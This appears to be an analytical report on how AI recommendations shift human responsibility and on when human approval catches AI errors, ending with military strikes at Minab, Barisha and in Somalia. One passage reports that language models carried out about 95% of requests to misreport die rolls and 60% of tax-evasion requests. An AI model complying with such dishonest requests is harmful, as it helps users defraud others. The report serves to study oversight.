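People were more lenient towards humans when they judged a wartime story. In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, 307 people in the US, Japan and Germany read about a general who sends an aircraft to attack a factory. The pilot, a man in some versions and an AI in others, instead bombs a column of surrendering soldiers. Participants were fairly willing to hold the AI morally responsible, and they partly excused humans who had acted with it. The story described the AI as "fully capable of taking its own decisions", so both results fit the idea that people excuse a human to the extent that they think the machine was free to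 choose.

### What people do from further away

Observers' ratings are weak evidence of how the people in a chain behave. Kilham and Mann (1974) studied this with a version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which volunteers followed orders to give what they believed were electric shocks. They divided the job between a transmitter, who relayed the order, and an executant, who carried it out. The transmitters obeyed more than the executants. Paharia and colleagues (2009) found that people judge a harm more leniently when a company causes it through an intermediary.

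In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2022), participants earned five cents for each real, mildly painful shock delivered. As commanders, they decided on each trial whether to order a shock, which either a human or a robot then delivered. As intermediaries, they passed the experimenter's orders on to a human. They rated their own responsibility at 81% or 82% as commanders and 56% as intermediaries. This counts against the pessimistic hypothesis in *Only giving orders?* that neither the person who gives an order nor the person who carries it out feels responsible.

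The number of shocks was about the same in each role, roughly 24, but commanders could order up to 60, while the experimenter told intermediaries to give only 30. The similar totals therefore don't show that feeling less responsible made no difference. Participants chose a shock on about 40% of trials when they were free to decide and passed on 82% of the orders to give one. To spare the victim, ten of the 40 participants refused at least some of those orders. Replacing the human who delivered the shock with a robot made no detectable difference to how many shocks commanders ordered.

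Accepting responsibility doesn't guarantee careful conduct. *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes research in which people said they accepted responsibility when using a self-driving car, but their sense of agency didn't significantly affect whether they intended to take back control if something went wrong.

The largest effects on behaviour come from experiments on cheating. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, showed 597 Americans ten die rolls and paid them one cent for each point they reported. Some reported the rolls themselves, and about 95% of them were honest. The others had to let a simple program do the reporting:

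- If they had to specify which number the program should report for each roll, about 75% asked for honest reports.
- If they chose an example dataset to train it, about 50% chose the honest one.
- If they set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", only about 15% chose full accuracy.

In a second study, 801 people chose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were nearly the same as in the first study.

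All three machine conditions put one program between the person and the false report, but they differed in how explicitly the person had to state the lie. Köbis and colleagues argue that a vague instruction lets people profit from cheating without seeing themselves as cheats. The 15% figure needs careful interpretation, because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so someone who chose at random would have been honest about 14% of the time. But the main findings also held when the researchers compared the numbers reported instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

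When participants wrote their instructions in ordinary language, they asked for about as much cheating from a machine as from a human in the die task, and only slightly more in a similar task about evading tax. Human agents, however, carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, although refusing cost them money, while the language models carried out about 95% in the die task and 60% in the tax task. For requests of this kind, replacing a human assistant with a program may therefore remove a chance to stop a harm. The four models, from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are several generations old, so current ones may behave differently. Even these older models cheated much less when a line at the end of the user's instructions explicitly forbade misreporting.

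Other experiments on delegation have had mixed results. In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, people who involved an AI in dividing money gave the recipient significantly less. More generous people were more likely to involve it, presumably because they had more guilt to avoid. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports the opposite effect in a game about a shared danger. Whether delegation makes people selfish probably depends on what they can ask for and how openly they have to ask.

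### From online readers to juries and soldiers

People's responses to a two-minute story are reasonable evidence of the intuitions they would bring to a jury room, and Carro and Lagnado point out that decisions on legal causation often rest on common sense. But jurors hear disputed evidence, receive instructions on the law and argue with one another before reaching a verdict that has consequences for somebody. None of the experiments above tested whether a gap of twenty points on a scale would persist under those conditions. Officials' circumstances differ even more from those of the people who read the stories, because officials decide many similar cases under written rules and may have to defend their decisions to a superior.

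In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), military cadets played drone operators who had to decide whether to attack when civilians might be at risk. Input from an AI influenced their decisions in the morally difficult cases. The cadets reported feeling less responsible when they worked with the AI, whether it was aggressive or cautious.

In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American cadets worked for three months with an adviser, which was a robot for 41 of them and a human for the other 21. The cadets then faced a hypothetical choice between the lives of soldiers and civilians. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 30 cadets changed their answer, and the proportion was almost the same for robot and human advisers. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed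 their answer again. Every cadet received advice, so some of the changes may have come from answering the same question repeatedly. The setting was far more realistic than an online story, although the choice was still hypothetical.

Soldiers may also experience orders differently from civilians. *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* notes that earlier experiments on coercion used civilian volunteers, who may have more autonomy than military personnel. In *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, officer cadets had a lower sense of agency than civilians when disobeying orders, even to help someone. The rate at which civilians refuse harmful orders in a laboratory is therefore a poor guide to the rate among officers.

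## When does a human approval step stop a wrong recommendation?

An officer who is willing to refuse an order will do so only if she notices that something is wrong. Armed forces and public offices often respond to worries about AI mistakes by pointing to the person who approves each recommendation, and laws such as the AI Act also rely on human oversight. Witnesses told the US Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled military decisions, as Oliverio reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). Whether an approval step is enough depends on its pass rate, which depends on the conditions in which the approver works.

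### What the approver needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets four necessary conditions for an effective overseer. The person must be able to change the outcome, understand the situation well enough, have control over their own actions and attention, and intend to do the job properly. In practice, the approver therefore needs enough time for each case, information that did not come from the system under review, the competence to judge it, the authority to refuse, and no penalty for refusing.

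The bail officer had the authority to refuse but lacked independent information. If the office added to her screen the record the model used to calculate the score, she would see the same missed appointment that the clerk's wrong digit created, so she would still lack independent information. The sign-in sheet in the court's file is independent because the man signed it himself.

The authority to refuse may also affect how well reviewers understand what they are approving, since a reviewer who can't refuse has little reason to study the case. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment on overseeing a drone in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the drone's crash.

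Reviewers also cannot correct cases that never reach them, such as those that the bail office's filter wrongly discards. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), on AI in public services, points out that even competent reviewers' oversight depends partly on which outputs reach them. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated the effect for the American food-aid programme. Assuming that reviewers corrected 60% of the real errors an AI flagged, 17 jurisdictions would meet a target for payment errors by reviewing only flagged cases, and 24 would meet it if ordinary review of other cases continued as well.

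### A thousand recommendations

Suppose an AI system recommends 1,000 arrests in a day and 10 of them are wrong. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors stops 8 and lets 2 through. If a second reviewer checks every approved case, catches 80% of errors and works independently of the first, the expected number falls to

10 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.4

or two wrongful arrests every five days.

If both reviewers read the same faulty record, however, the second may catch neither of the 2 wrong recommendations that the first missed. If the first reviewer missed one because of a faulty record and the other because of tiredness, the second reviewer would reduce the expected number that get through to 1.2.

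Twenty reviewers working 12 hours have 14,400 minutes between them, or 14.4 minutes for each case if nobody takes a break. If the office wants two people to read every case and hires nobody, each reading gets 7.2 minutes. Suppose that in half the time a reviewer catches only 60% of errors:

| Arrangement | Minutes per reading | Errors each reviewer catches | Wrongful arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 reviewers, one per case | 14.4 | 80% | 2 |
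| 40 reviewers, two per case, independent evidence | 14.4 | 80% | 0.4 |
| 20 reviewers, two per case, independent evidence | 7.2 | 60% | 1.6 |
| 20 reviewers, two per case, same faulty record | 7.2 | 60% | up to 4 |

The last arrangement has twice as many approvals as the first and may let through twice as many errors.

Reviewers will also refuse some correct recommendations. If the single reviewers refuse 5% of the 990 correct ones, they make about 50 mistaken refusals while stopping 8 wrongful arrests. A manager who looks only at the refusals will see that roughly six in seven were mistaken, and may well tell the staff to refuse less often. Even a good reviewer will look overcautious when errors are rare, so it is very important in practice that reviewers are not penalized for refusing.

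Wrong recommendations are also hard to catch because they are rare. Each of the 20 reviewers reads 50 cases a day and sees a wrong one about every two days, and it's hard to stay suspicious for that long. Experiments don't reproduce this part of the job because they usually include wrong advice much more often.

### Experiments in which people gave way

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) used a simulated drone mission to test whether people resist a machine's advice when lives are at stake. The 135 participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, half with a symbol for enemies and half with one for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its own opinion, and the participant answered again and then chose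 whether to fire a missile. The robot had warned that it could be wrong, and it disagreed with the participant at random in half of the 12 rounds.

When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58.3% of the time. Their first answers were right in 72.1% of rounds, but after a disagreement only 53.8% of their final answers were right. In an online repeat with 423 people, the reversal rate was 67.3%, and accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, below the 50% expected by chance.

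Holbrook and colleagues did not design the task to resemble real targeting. Participants could not check anything because the marked image had gone, and nobody told them whether earlier answers had been right. Those who reversed their first answer had also been less sure of it (about 49 on a scale of 100) than those who kept theirs (66), and it is reasonable to listen to a second opinion when unsure. The experiment does show that a person without independent evidence can be a very poor check, even with full authority to refuse and a reminder that mistakes could kill children.

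Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave people a task in which they could usually check the advice themselves. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to use the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide, within seven or ten seconds, whether it was friendly or hostile. An AI or a human analyst then offered an answer that was right or wrong at random, and participants changed theirs in 23% of the rounds with advice. Knowing a little about AI seemed to make people more willing to follow it. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Much of the advice was correct, so switching was often an improvement, and these figures don't measure how often people accepted wrong advice.

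Experienced reviewers catch more wrong recommendations, but they still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Unlike Holbrook's participants, the radiologists could see the evidence throughout.

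### Soldiers and police officers

More recent experiments with military participants have found much less deference. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a guide, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, and the public did so in 9.0%. In trials with wrong advice, the rates were about 8% and 18% after adjusting for differences such as skill in the practice rounds.

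Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the gap, though they can't prove it. The cadets also knew more about AI and took the survey three years later than the public did.

They report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that undue distrust is more common than undue trust. That figure probably overstates distrust, because it counts everyone who did not switch answers as rejecting the advice. The cadets' results cover 516 trials, about as many as all their easier rounds with AI advice, so those trials seem to include rounds in which a cadet already had the right answer and the AI agreed.

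Israeli personnel were also wary of machine advice. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 members of the military. Shereshevsky reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system, especially if many civilians might die. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

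This is good evidence against the assumption that soldiers defer to a machine because it is a machine. It is weaker evidence about how often reviewers approve wrong recommendations, since people can trust an AI less than a colleague and still approve too many of its errors. Participants in a study may also take more care than reviewers in a long war. Early press reports said Israeli reviewers in Gaza had only seconds for each target, although Kahn and colleagues think those reports are probably wrong.

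In an Australian experiment, machine labels made no clear difference to trainee officers' decisions about whether to shoot. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, showed the trainees film clips of a person who produced either a weapon or a harmless object, such as a phone. The screen showed a correct label, an incorrect one or none. The labels had no significant effect on the 54 trainees in the first round. The researchers suspected that the clips were too clear for anyone to need a label, so they blurred the footage for another 27 trainees. Correct decisions fell from 77.6% to 69.4%, but the labels still had no significant effect. With only 27 people, though, the second round could easily have missed a moderate effect.

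Police officers seem to trust a predictive system only when it confirms what they already think, even if it explains its recommendation. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen found this in a study reported in ALGOPOL's *New publication about the influence of (explainable) AI on police officers’ judgment* (2023). Officers' approval is therefore a useful check on recommendations that surprise them, but a poor one on a false accusation against someone they already suspect. Evidence on police is still scarce. In July 2026, the College of Policing's *AI-assisted risk assessment in investigative contexts* (2026) was seeking at least 120 responses for a new experiment, or about 24 for each version.

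People's reports of their own scepticism cannot safely replace such tests. In the three-month study by Tossell and colleagues, cadets advised by a robot wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals, and none reported following the robot blindly. Yet they changed their answers about as often as cadets advised by a human.

The calculation therefore can't use a single rate of automation bias. People deferred to the system most when they were unsure and couldn't check, or when it had just been right ten times in a row. They resisted more when they could see the answer for themselves or had reason to ask how well the system had been tested. A very accurate system might make people more likely to defer. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

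### What has improved review

The popular remedy of making people decide before they see the advice is weak by itself. Holbrook's participants all answered first, but they still abandoned their answers in most disagreements. Holbrook and colleagues suggest stronger versions, such as requiring a period of thought or showing advice only on request. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures reduced overtrust, although the task was planning healthy meals. An office could also record the first answer and send every disagreement to someone with different evidence, so that a reviewer couldn't switch to the advice unnoticed.

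Telling people how reliable the system is has had mixed results. West Point cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had "undergone extensive testing" as when it was still in testing, but comparable members of the public switched at almost the same rate in both cases. Showing a confidence score beside each recommendation can also mislead people. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, randomly assigned confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84 to three candidates and asked 149 people to compare their faces with a robber's. Participants rated the face with the highest score as the most similar, at 4.2 out of 7, compared with 3.2 for the face with the lowest.

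The scores did not change whom they picked, since the candidate with each score received about a third of the identifications. But 110 of the 149 picked someone, even though all three candidates were look-alikes the researchers had found online. Stewart and Kukucka also describe an experiment in which fingerprint examiners received a shuffled list of prints and more often declared a match with whichever print was at the top. Some examiners therefore want software to hide its scores and shuffle its candidates. That would remove a source of bias, but it would also remove any real information in the scores.

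Explanations work best when they point reviewers to evidence they can check. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant for reviewing debt cases in which a court may rule against someone who never responded. The assistant cited material in the case documents for each legal requirement. Reviewers' accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, and they spent over 25% less time on each requirement. They also made 62% fewer errors about the debt's balance when the lender wrote it off.

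An explanation that only makes a recommendation more persuasive could raise the pass rate. In the Israeli experiments, more detailed information closed the gap between trust in the system and trust in human officers, which is an improvement only if the system deserved that trust. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which simplistic or mentally demanding explanations made misplaced trust more likely. *Confirmation bias* (2025) tested ways to help people judge an AI that is usually but not always right, and found that useful help was hard to provide.

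The office could also plant known errors among the real cases and count how many the reviewers catch. Airports test baggage screeners this way, by inserting images of weapons into X-rays. None of the experiments above tried it, so its effect on vigilance in these settings is uncertain, but it would at least measure how often reviewers approve wrong recommendations. If the office planted 100 wrong recommendations and its reviewers caught 80, the true catch rate would probably lie between about 71% and 87%. The extra cases would cut the time available for each case from 14.4 minutes to 13.1. The office would also need a reliable way to remove planted cases after approval, or the test could lead to a wrongful arrest.

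Such measurements are worth making because an approval step can seem well designed and still fail. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control that needs its own validation, including its timing and the ways it fails.

### Comparing whole chains

Defenders of these systems can fairly reply that people make mistakes without them too. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that output. A fair evaluation compares how the whole chain performs with and without the system on similar cases.

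The comparison should also include a third chain, the system with no reviewer, which is sometimes the most accurate. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, 2024) describes earlier work in which people matched faces with help from a simulated recognition system. On average they did worse than the system would have done alone, because they overturned its correct answers or failed to correct its errors.

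That is a strong argument against adding a reviewer merely for reassurance, but it isn't conclusive when the harm is irreversible. Overall accuracy counts a missed match and a false one equally, whereas a wrongful arrest may be much worse than a delayed one. The reviewer's powers also matter. The people in the face-matching task could change a correct "no match" to a false match. An approver who can only refuse cannot add a wrongful arrest to those the system recommends, although she can stop justified ones. She could still cause harm indirectly if the people who build or run the system take less care because they expect her to catch its mistakes.

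The comparison has to include the number of recommendations as well as their accuracy. To illustrate the difference in scale, Shereshevsky compares a human-led process that finds a hundred lawful targets in a year with an AI system that generates fifty in a day. Suppose that before the bail office bought its system, its staff proposed 100 arrests in a given period, 5 of them wrong, and a reviewer caught 80% of the errors, so one wrongful arrest got through. With the system, there are 1,000 proposals and 10 errors in the same period, and at the same catch rate 2 get through. Each recommendation is now five times less likely to end in a wrongful arrest, but twice as many people are wrongly arrested. Whether the new chain is better depends on how much good the additional 900 proposals do, and on whether the reviewer can still catch 80% of the errors with a tenth of the time for each proposal.

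## What part did AI recommendations play in documented military strikes?

Armed forces have faced the same problem of volume. The United States opened its war on Iran on 28 February 2026 by striking more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One was a primary school with children in its classrooms, and an AI system had reportedly recommended the site. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, when *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reviewed the first nine months of the war. Most of the public evidence therefore comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

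### Six phases and one program

US doctrine divides targeting into a cycle of six phases, which Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the school strike, lists in order:

1. The commander sets objectives and gives guidance.
2. Staff develop targets, which means nominating them, confirming that each is a lawful military objective and ranking them.
3. Planners work out which weapons and other capabilities suit each target.
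4. The commander decides what to strike and assigns forces.
5. Units plan their missions and carry them out.
6. Analysts assess what the strikes did.

In phase two, targeting officers assess whether a building is a barracks or a school. Doctrine requires them to review intelligence from all sources rather than just accept a label in a database. They share responsibility with a military lawyer at each level of command, who must confirm that the target is lawful, and with the commander who approves it. Target vetting, a further step that tests the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, is optional, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times report.

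The name Maven covers two kinds of software. Project Maven began as a Pentagon programme to train computer vision algorithms, which detect vehicles and other objects, on drone video. Google worked on it until 2018 and left after protests, and Palantir, an American data company, took over. The Maven Smart System is Palantir's platform. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes it as a single tool for viewing and combining data from drones, radar, satellites and text. It matters which one people mean by "Maven", because a program that detects vehicles can go wrong in quite different ways from one that recommends targets from stored records.

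Maven's functions span phases two to five. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the platform can suggest targets and help staff rank them, and that staff plan strikes in it by clicking and dragging, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference in March that Maven also identified the unit best placed to strike a target and proposed an angle of attack and munitions, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. A person still approves each strike, so Maven is a decision-support system.

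Albergotti describes Claude, Anthropic's language model, as a tool within Maven for scanning and summarising documents. The Decoder, drawing on earlier reports, writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The public accounts don't establish which component recommended the school.

### The record that nobody corrected

Missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran, during morning lessons. The school stood next to a base of the Revolutionary Guard's navy. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 people killed, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The prosecutor in Minab counted 156, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), while Iranian state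 media reported 182. The UN mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The US State Department said it did not consider the mission's report credible.

The building had once been part of the base. Just Security reports that between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up between the two, the watchtowers came down and three public entrances opened. The school also gained blue and pink walls and a playing field marked out on its paved yard. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays a Bloomberg investigation that dates the end of the building work to 2017. By 2018 a satellite image showed a football pitch and playground markings.

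From then on, the American record was wrong, because the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which oversees the military's target database, still listed the building as part of the naval base. Its analysts were the first people who could have prevented the strike, and public information would have been enough. The school had been findable online for years, and Albergotti mentions that it even appeared in a scan of Iranian business listings.

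In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool was not connected to the official target database. The Decoder reports that at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to that database. The analyst might have prevented the strike by pressing the DIA to change the entry, though no published account explains whether that was part of the job or whether anyone tried. The people who ran the databases had a better chance of preventing it, because a link between the two systems would have passed on this note and every other one like it.

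They also had plenty of warning. The target database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had pointed out long-standing deficiencies by 2020.

Staff then reviewed the building several more times without updating the entry. The New York Times reported that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the playground was already visible from above, so the imagery's age can't fully explain the error. As a further explanation, Albergotti suggests that a reviewer who doesn't compare new images with older ones has little reason to doubt that a building beside a naval base belongs to the base. Any of those reviewers could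 have stopped the error, but each seems to have started from the existing label and found nothing to contradict it.

### From the warnings to the missiles

The military's own platform for developing targets contained repeated alerts to re-verify outdated intelligence, and three sources told CNN that senior officers ignored them, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Two of those sources said commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war, Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

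Those commanders probably had the best chance of anyone to prevent the strike. They had the authority, and they had notice that the data was old. Because a school doesn't move, they could have struck the base and left the doubtful building for later. But an alert that a record is old is much weaker than an alert that it is wrong. Analysts could not update everything before the strikes began, which suggests that a great many targets carried the same alert. If so, it gave the commanders little help in choosing among them.

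Still, checking the targets would not have been an enormous task. If each target took one person an hour to compare with a current image and an online map, 125 people could have checked 1,000 targets in one eight-hour shift. The hour is a guess, and some targets would have taken far longer, but the school probably would not have, given what was painted on its walls.

Maven came next, though the published accounts don't establish its exact place in the order. According to Bloomberg's sources, who were involved in the internal review, the system included the site among those it recommended for attack on the first day. EconoTimes relays their view that some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, trusted such recommendations too much. Erfan's summary of the same investigation adds that some of these staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, which it didn't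 do for Minab.

A check that people wrongly believe in can do more harm than an ordinary link that lets errors through, because staff who think the software has already looked for old data have less reason to look themselves. Palantir could have prevented the strike by building a check for old data before the war, and the Pentagon could have asked for one. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, and so don't get them. Anyone on the targeting staff could also have asked exactly what Maven checked.

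According to Erfan's account of the Bloomberg investigation, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered cuts of roughly 90% to the staff of the Pentagon units that consider civilians near targets, leaving fewer than 20 people in the whole department. The team at Central Command went from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site. Spending ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets would have taken the remaining specialist about 21 eight-hour days. The people who had decided the team's size and role, months before anyone drew up the target list, therefore had most of the power to prevent the strike at this stage.

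At the approval stage, Albergotti writes, human reviewers normally recheck targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike and send anything odd for a computer-vision comparison of old and new satellite images. It is unclear whether anyone requested that comparison at Minab, or whether Central Command used the optional vetting step. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. Military lawyers would also have had to confirm the target, but Just Security points out that a legal review based on the DIA's old label could not have exposed the mistake.

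David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg did not describe Maven as ordering or carrying out the attack. A person therefore probably approved it. That person could have refused, but if every document they had was derived from the same database entry, they would have found little in those documents to make them refuse.

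An officer who saw where the first missile landed might have had one more chance to intervene, by calling off the rest. The UN mission counted two missiles and Just Security counted three. According to Just Security, the principal moved the pupils to a prayer room after the first impact and called their parents, and the second missile hit that room. Only the Pentagon's inquiry could establish whether anyone was watching, or whether the missiles flew to preset coordinates with no further human decision.

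### How much of this was Maven's doing?

Reporters who asked who or what was to blame have come back with different answers.

| Account | Based on | Main failure | Maven's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albergotti, Semafor, March | Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign | Analysts missed the changes or didn't add them to the database | No fault found; AI might have caught the error |
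| Cohen, CNN, July | Unnamed sources | Commanders bypassed warnings that the data was old | Not specified |
| Bloomberg, September, relayed by EconoTimes and Erfan | People involved in the internal review | Old intelligence, staff cuts and overreliance on AI | Recommended the site, and some staff trusted it too much |
| Palantir, relayed by Erfan | The company's statement to Bloomberg | The underlying data, for which it denies responsibility | No evidence that the software was at fault |

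These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. In all of them, the record was wrong and people, not software, had failed to correct it. According to Erfan's headline, the Pentagon blamed AI, but his article describes AI as one of three failures that compounded one another. The accounts disagree mainly about what happened after the wrong record entered the chain. Bloomberg's sources deserve more weight on this than Semafor's because they took part in the review. Much of Albergotti's Semafor article reconstructs what would usually have happened, and it appeared less than three weeks after the strike. Officials told reporters early on that an error by an AI-assisted system was unlikely, which fits Semafor's account, but the inquiry had hardly begun by then.

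CNN's account and Bloomberg's are harder to reconcile. If the targeting platform was full of alerts about old data, it is odd that staff were relying on Maven to flag it. Perhaps the alerts and the recommendations were in separate programs, or perhaps senior commanders dismissed the alerts and their juniors never saw them. If commanders knowingly skipped a check, they could have done the same with a paper list, and "overreliance on AI" understates their fault. The software's design is much more to blame if the staff never saw an alert.

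It is also uncertain whether Maven's recommendation was a but-for cause of the deaths. Albergotti's sources thought the compound had probably been on a list of targets the US had compiled over decades. Officers choosing from that list by hand might have picked it anyway. The wrong database entry is a but-for cause either way, like the outdated record in the earlier example of two systems that nominate the same house.

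However, there is a good argument that Maven's main contribution may have been speed rather than the choice of this building. Without software that turned hours of work into minutes, Central Command might have had to open the war with a shorter list of targets and more time for each. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the intelligence behind a target, and that mistakes will follow. On this view, the important output was a list of a thousand targets, and the school was a predictable kind of error in it. Records of when Maven recommended the site, and of who opened the file afterwards, would do much to settle the question.

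Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". After the strike, it added a function to Maven that re-reviews the intelligence behind a target for facts that would disqualify the target and inconsistencies that human reviewers have missed. Erfan reads this as a fix for the exact gap investigators described. The addition shows that such a check was feasible and took less than seven months to add, but it isn't an admission, since a company can improve a product without having had a duty to do so earlier.

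To save the school, the function would have needed access to the analyst's 2019 note, a recent image or a map. If it can read only the official target database, it will find a consistent but wrong entry, as the human reviewers did. It may also encourage the habit that Bloomberg's sources complained about, because staff now have a better reason to assume that Maven has checked. Nobody has published how many planted errors the function catches.

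This kind of disaster can happen without AI. Just Security cites the 1999 US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which reportedly relied on an outdated map. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that there was no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had become a moribund career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for it. Human review of targets was already weak well before the Iran war, and the software then increased the number of targets people had to check.

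### The car at Barisha

An AI output played a larger part in a 2019 strike in Syria, where a database hardly mattered. American special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, a 35-year-old farm worker named Barakat was going home from an olive press with two friends. Most American surveillance was focused on the compound. Shabibi, drawing on Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, writes that Maven's computer vision detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander then called in an attack.

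Helicopters hit the car and killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and part of the use of his left hand. The US military rejected his claim of harm. It opened a second review after an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, but never released the results. Maven's part became public only in 2026, with Manson's book.

Maven appears to have correctly detected a vehicle. The fatal mistake was the belief that the people inside were a threat, and nothing in the published account suggests that Maven supplied any evidence about them. Even a perfect detector would have found the same vehicle. Maven's overall accuracy was poor, however. Air Force Times reports that, according to Pentagon data published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below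 30% in conditions such as bad weather.

The output was also much closer to a but-for cause than the recommendation at Minab was. If both the observers and Maven had missed the car, the three men would probably have driven home, unless somebody had spotted them a minute later. Between the detection and the attack, the ground commander had the one known chance to prevent the deaths. He could have had the car watched for longer or let it go. But he was in the middle of a raid at night, with his surveillance pointed elsewhere and perhaps very little time, and an unexplained vehicle near his soldiers may have looked dangerous. He didn't know who was in the car, and a system that only detects vehicles couldn't provide that information.

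### Somalia before and after Maven

Single cases can't show whether such systems make strikes more or less dangerous for civilians overall. Airwars, an organisation that monitors civilian harm, tried to find out by comparing American strikes in Somalia in the two years before and the two years after December 2017, when the military introduced Maven's computer vision at an airbase there. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) relays the figures, from which the deaths per strike follow:

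| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but a difference of this size could easily be chance, since 1 in 7 of 64 strikes is only about nine.

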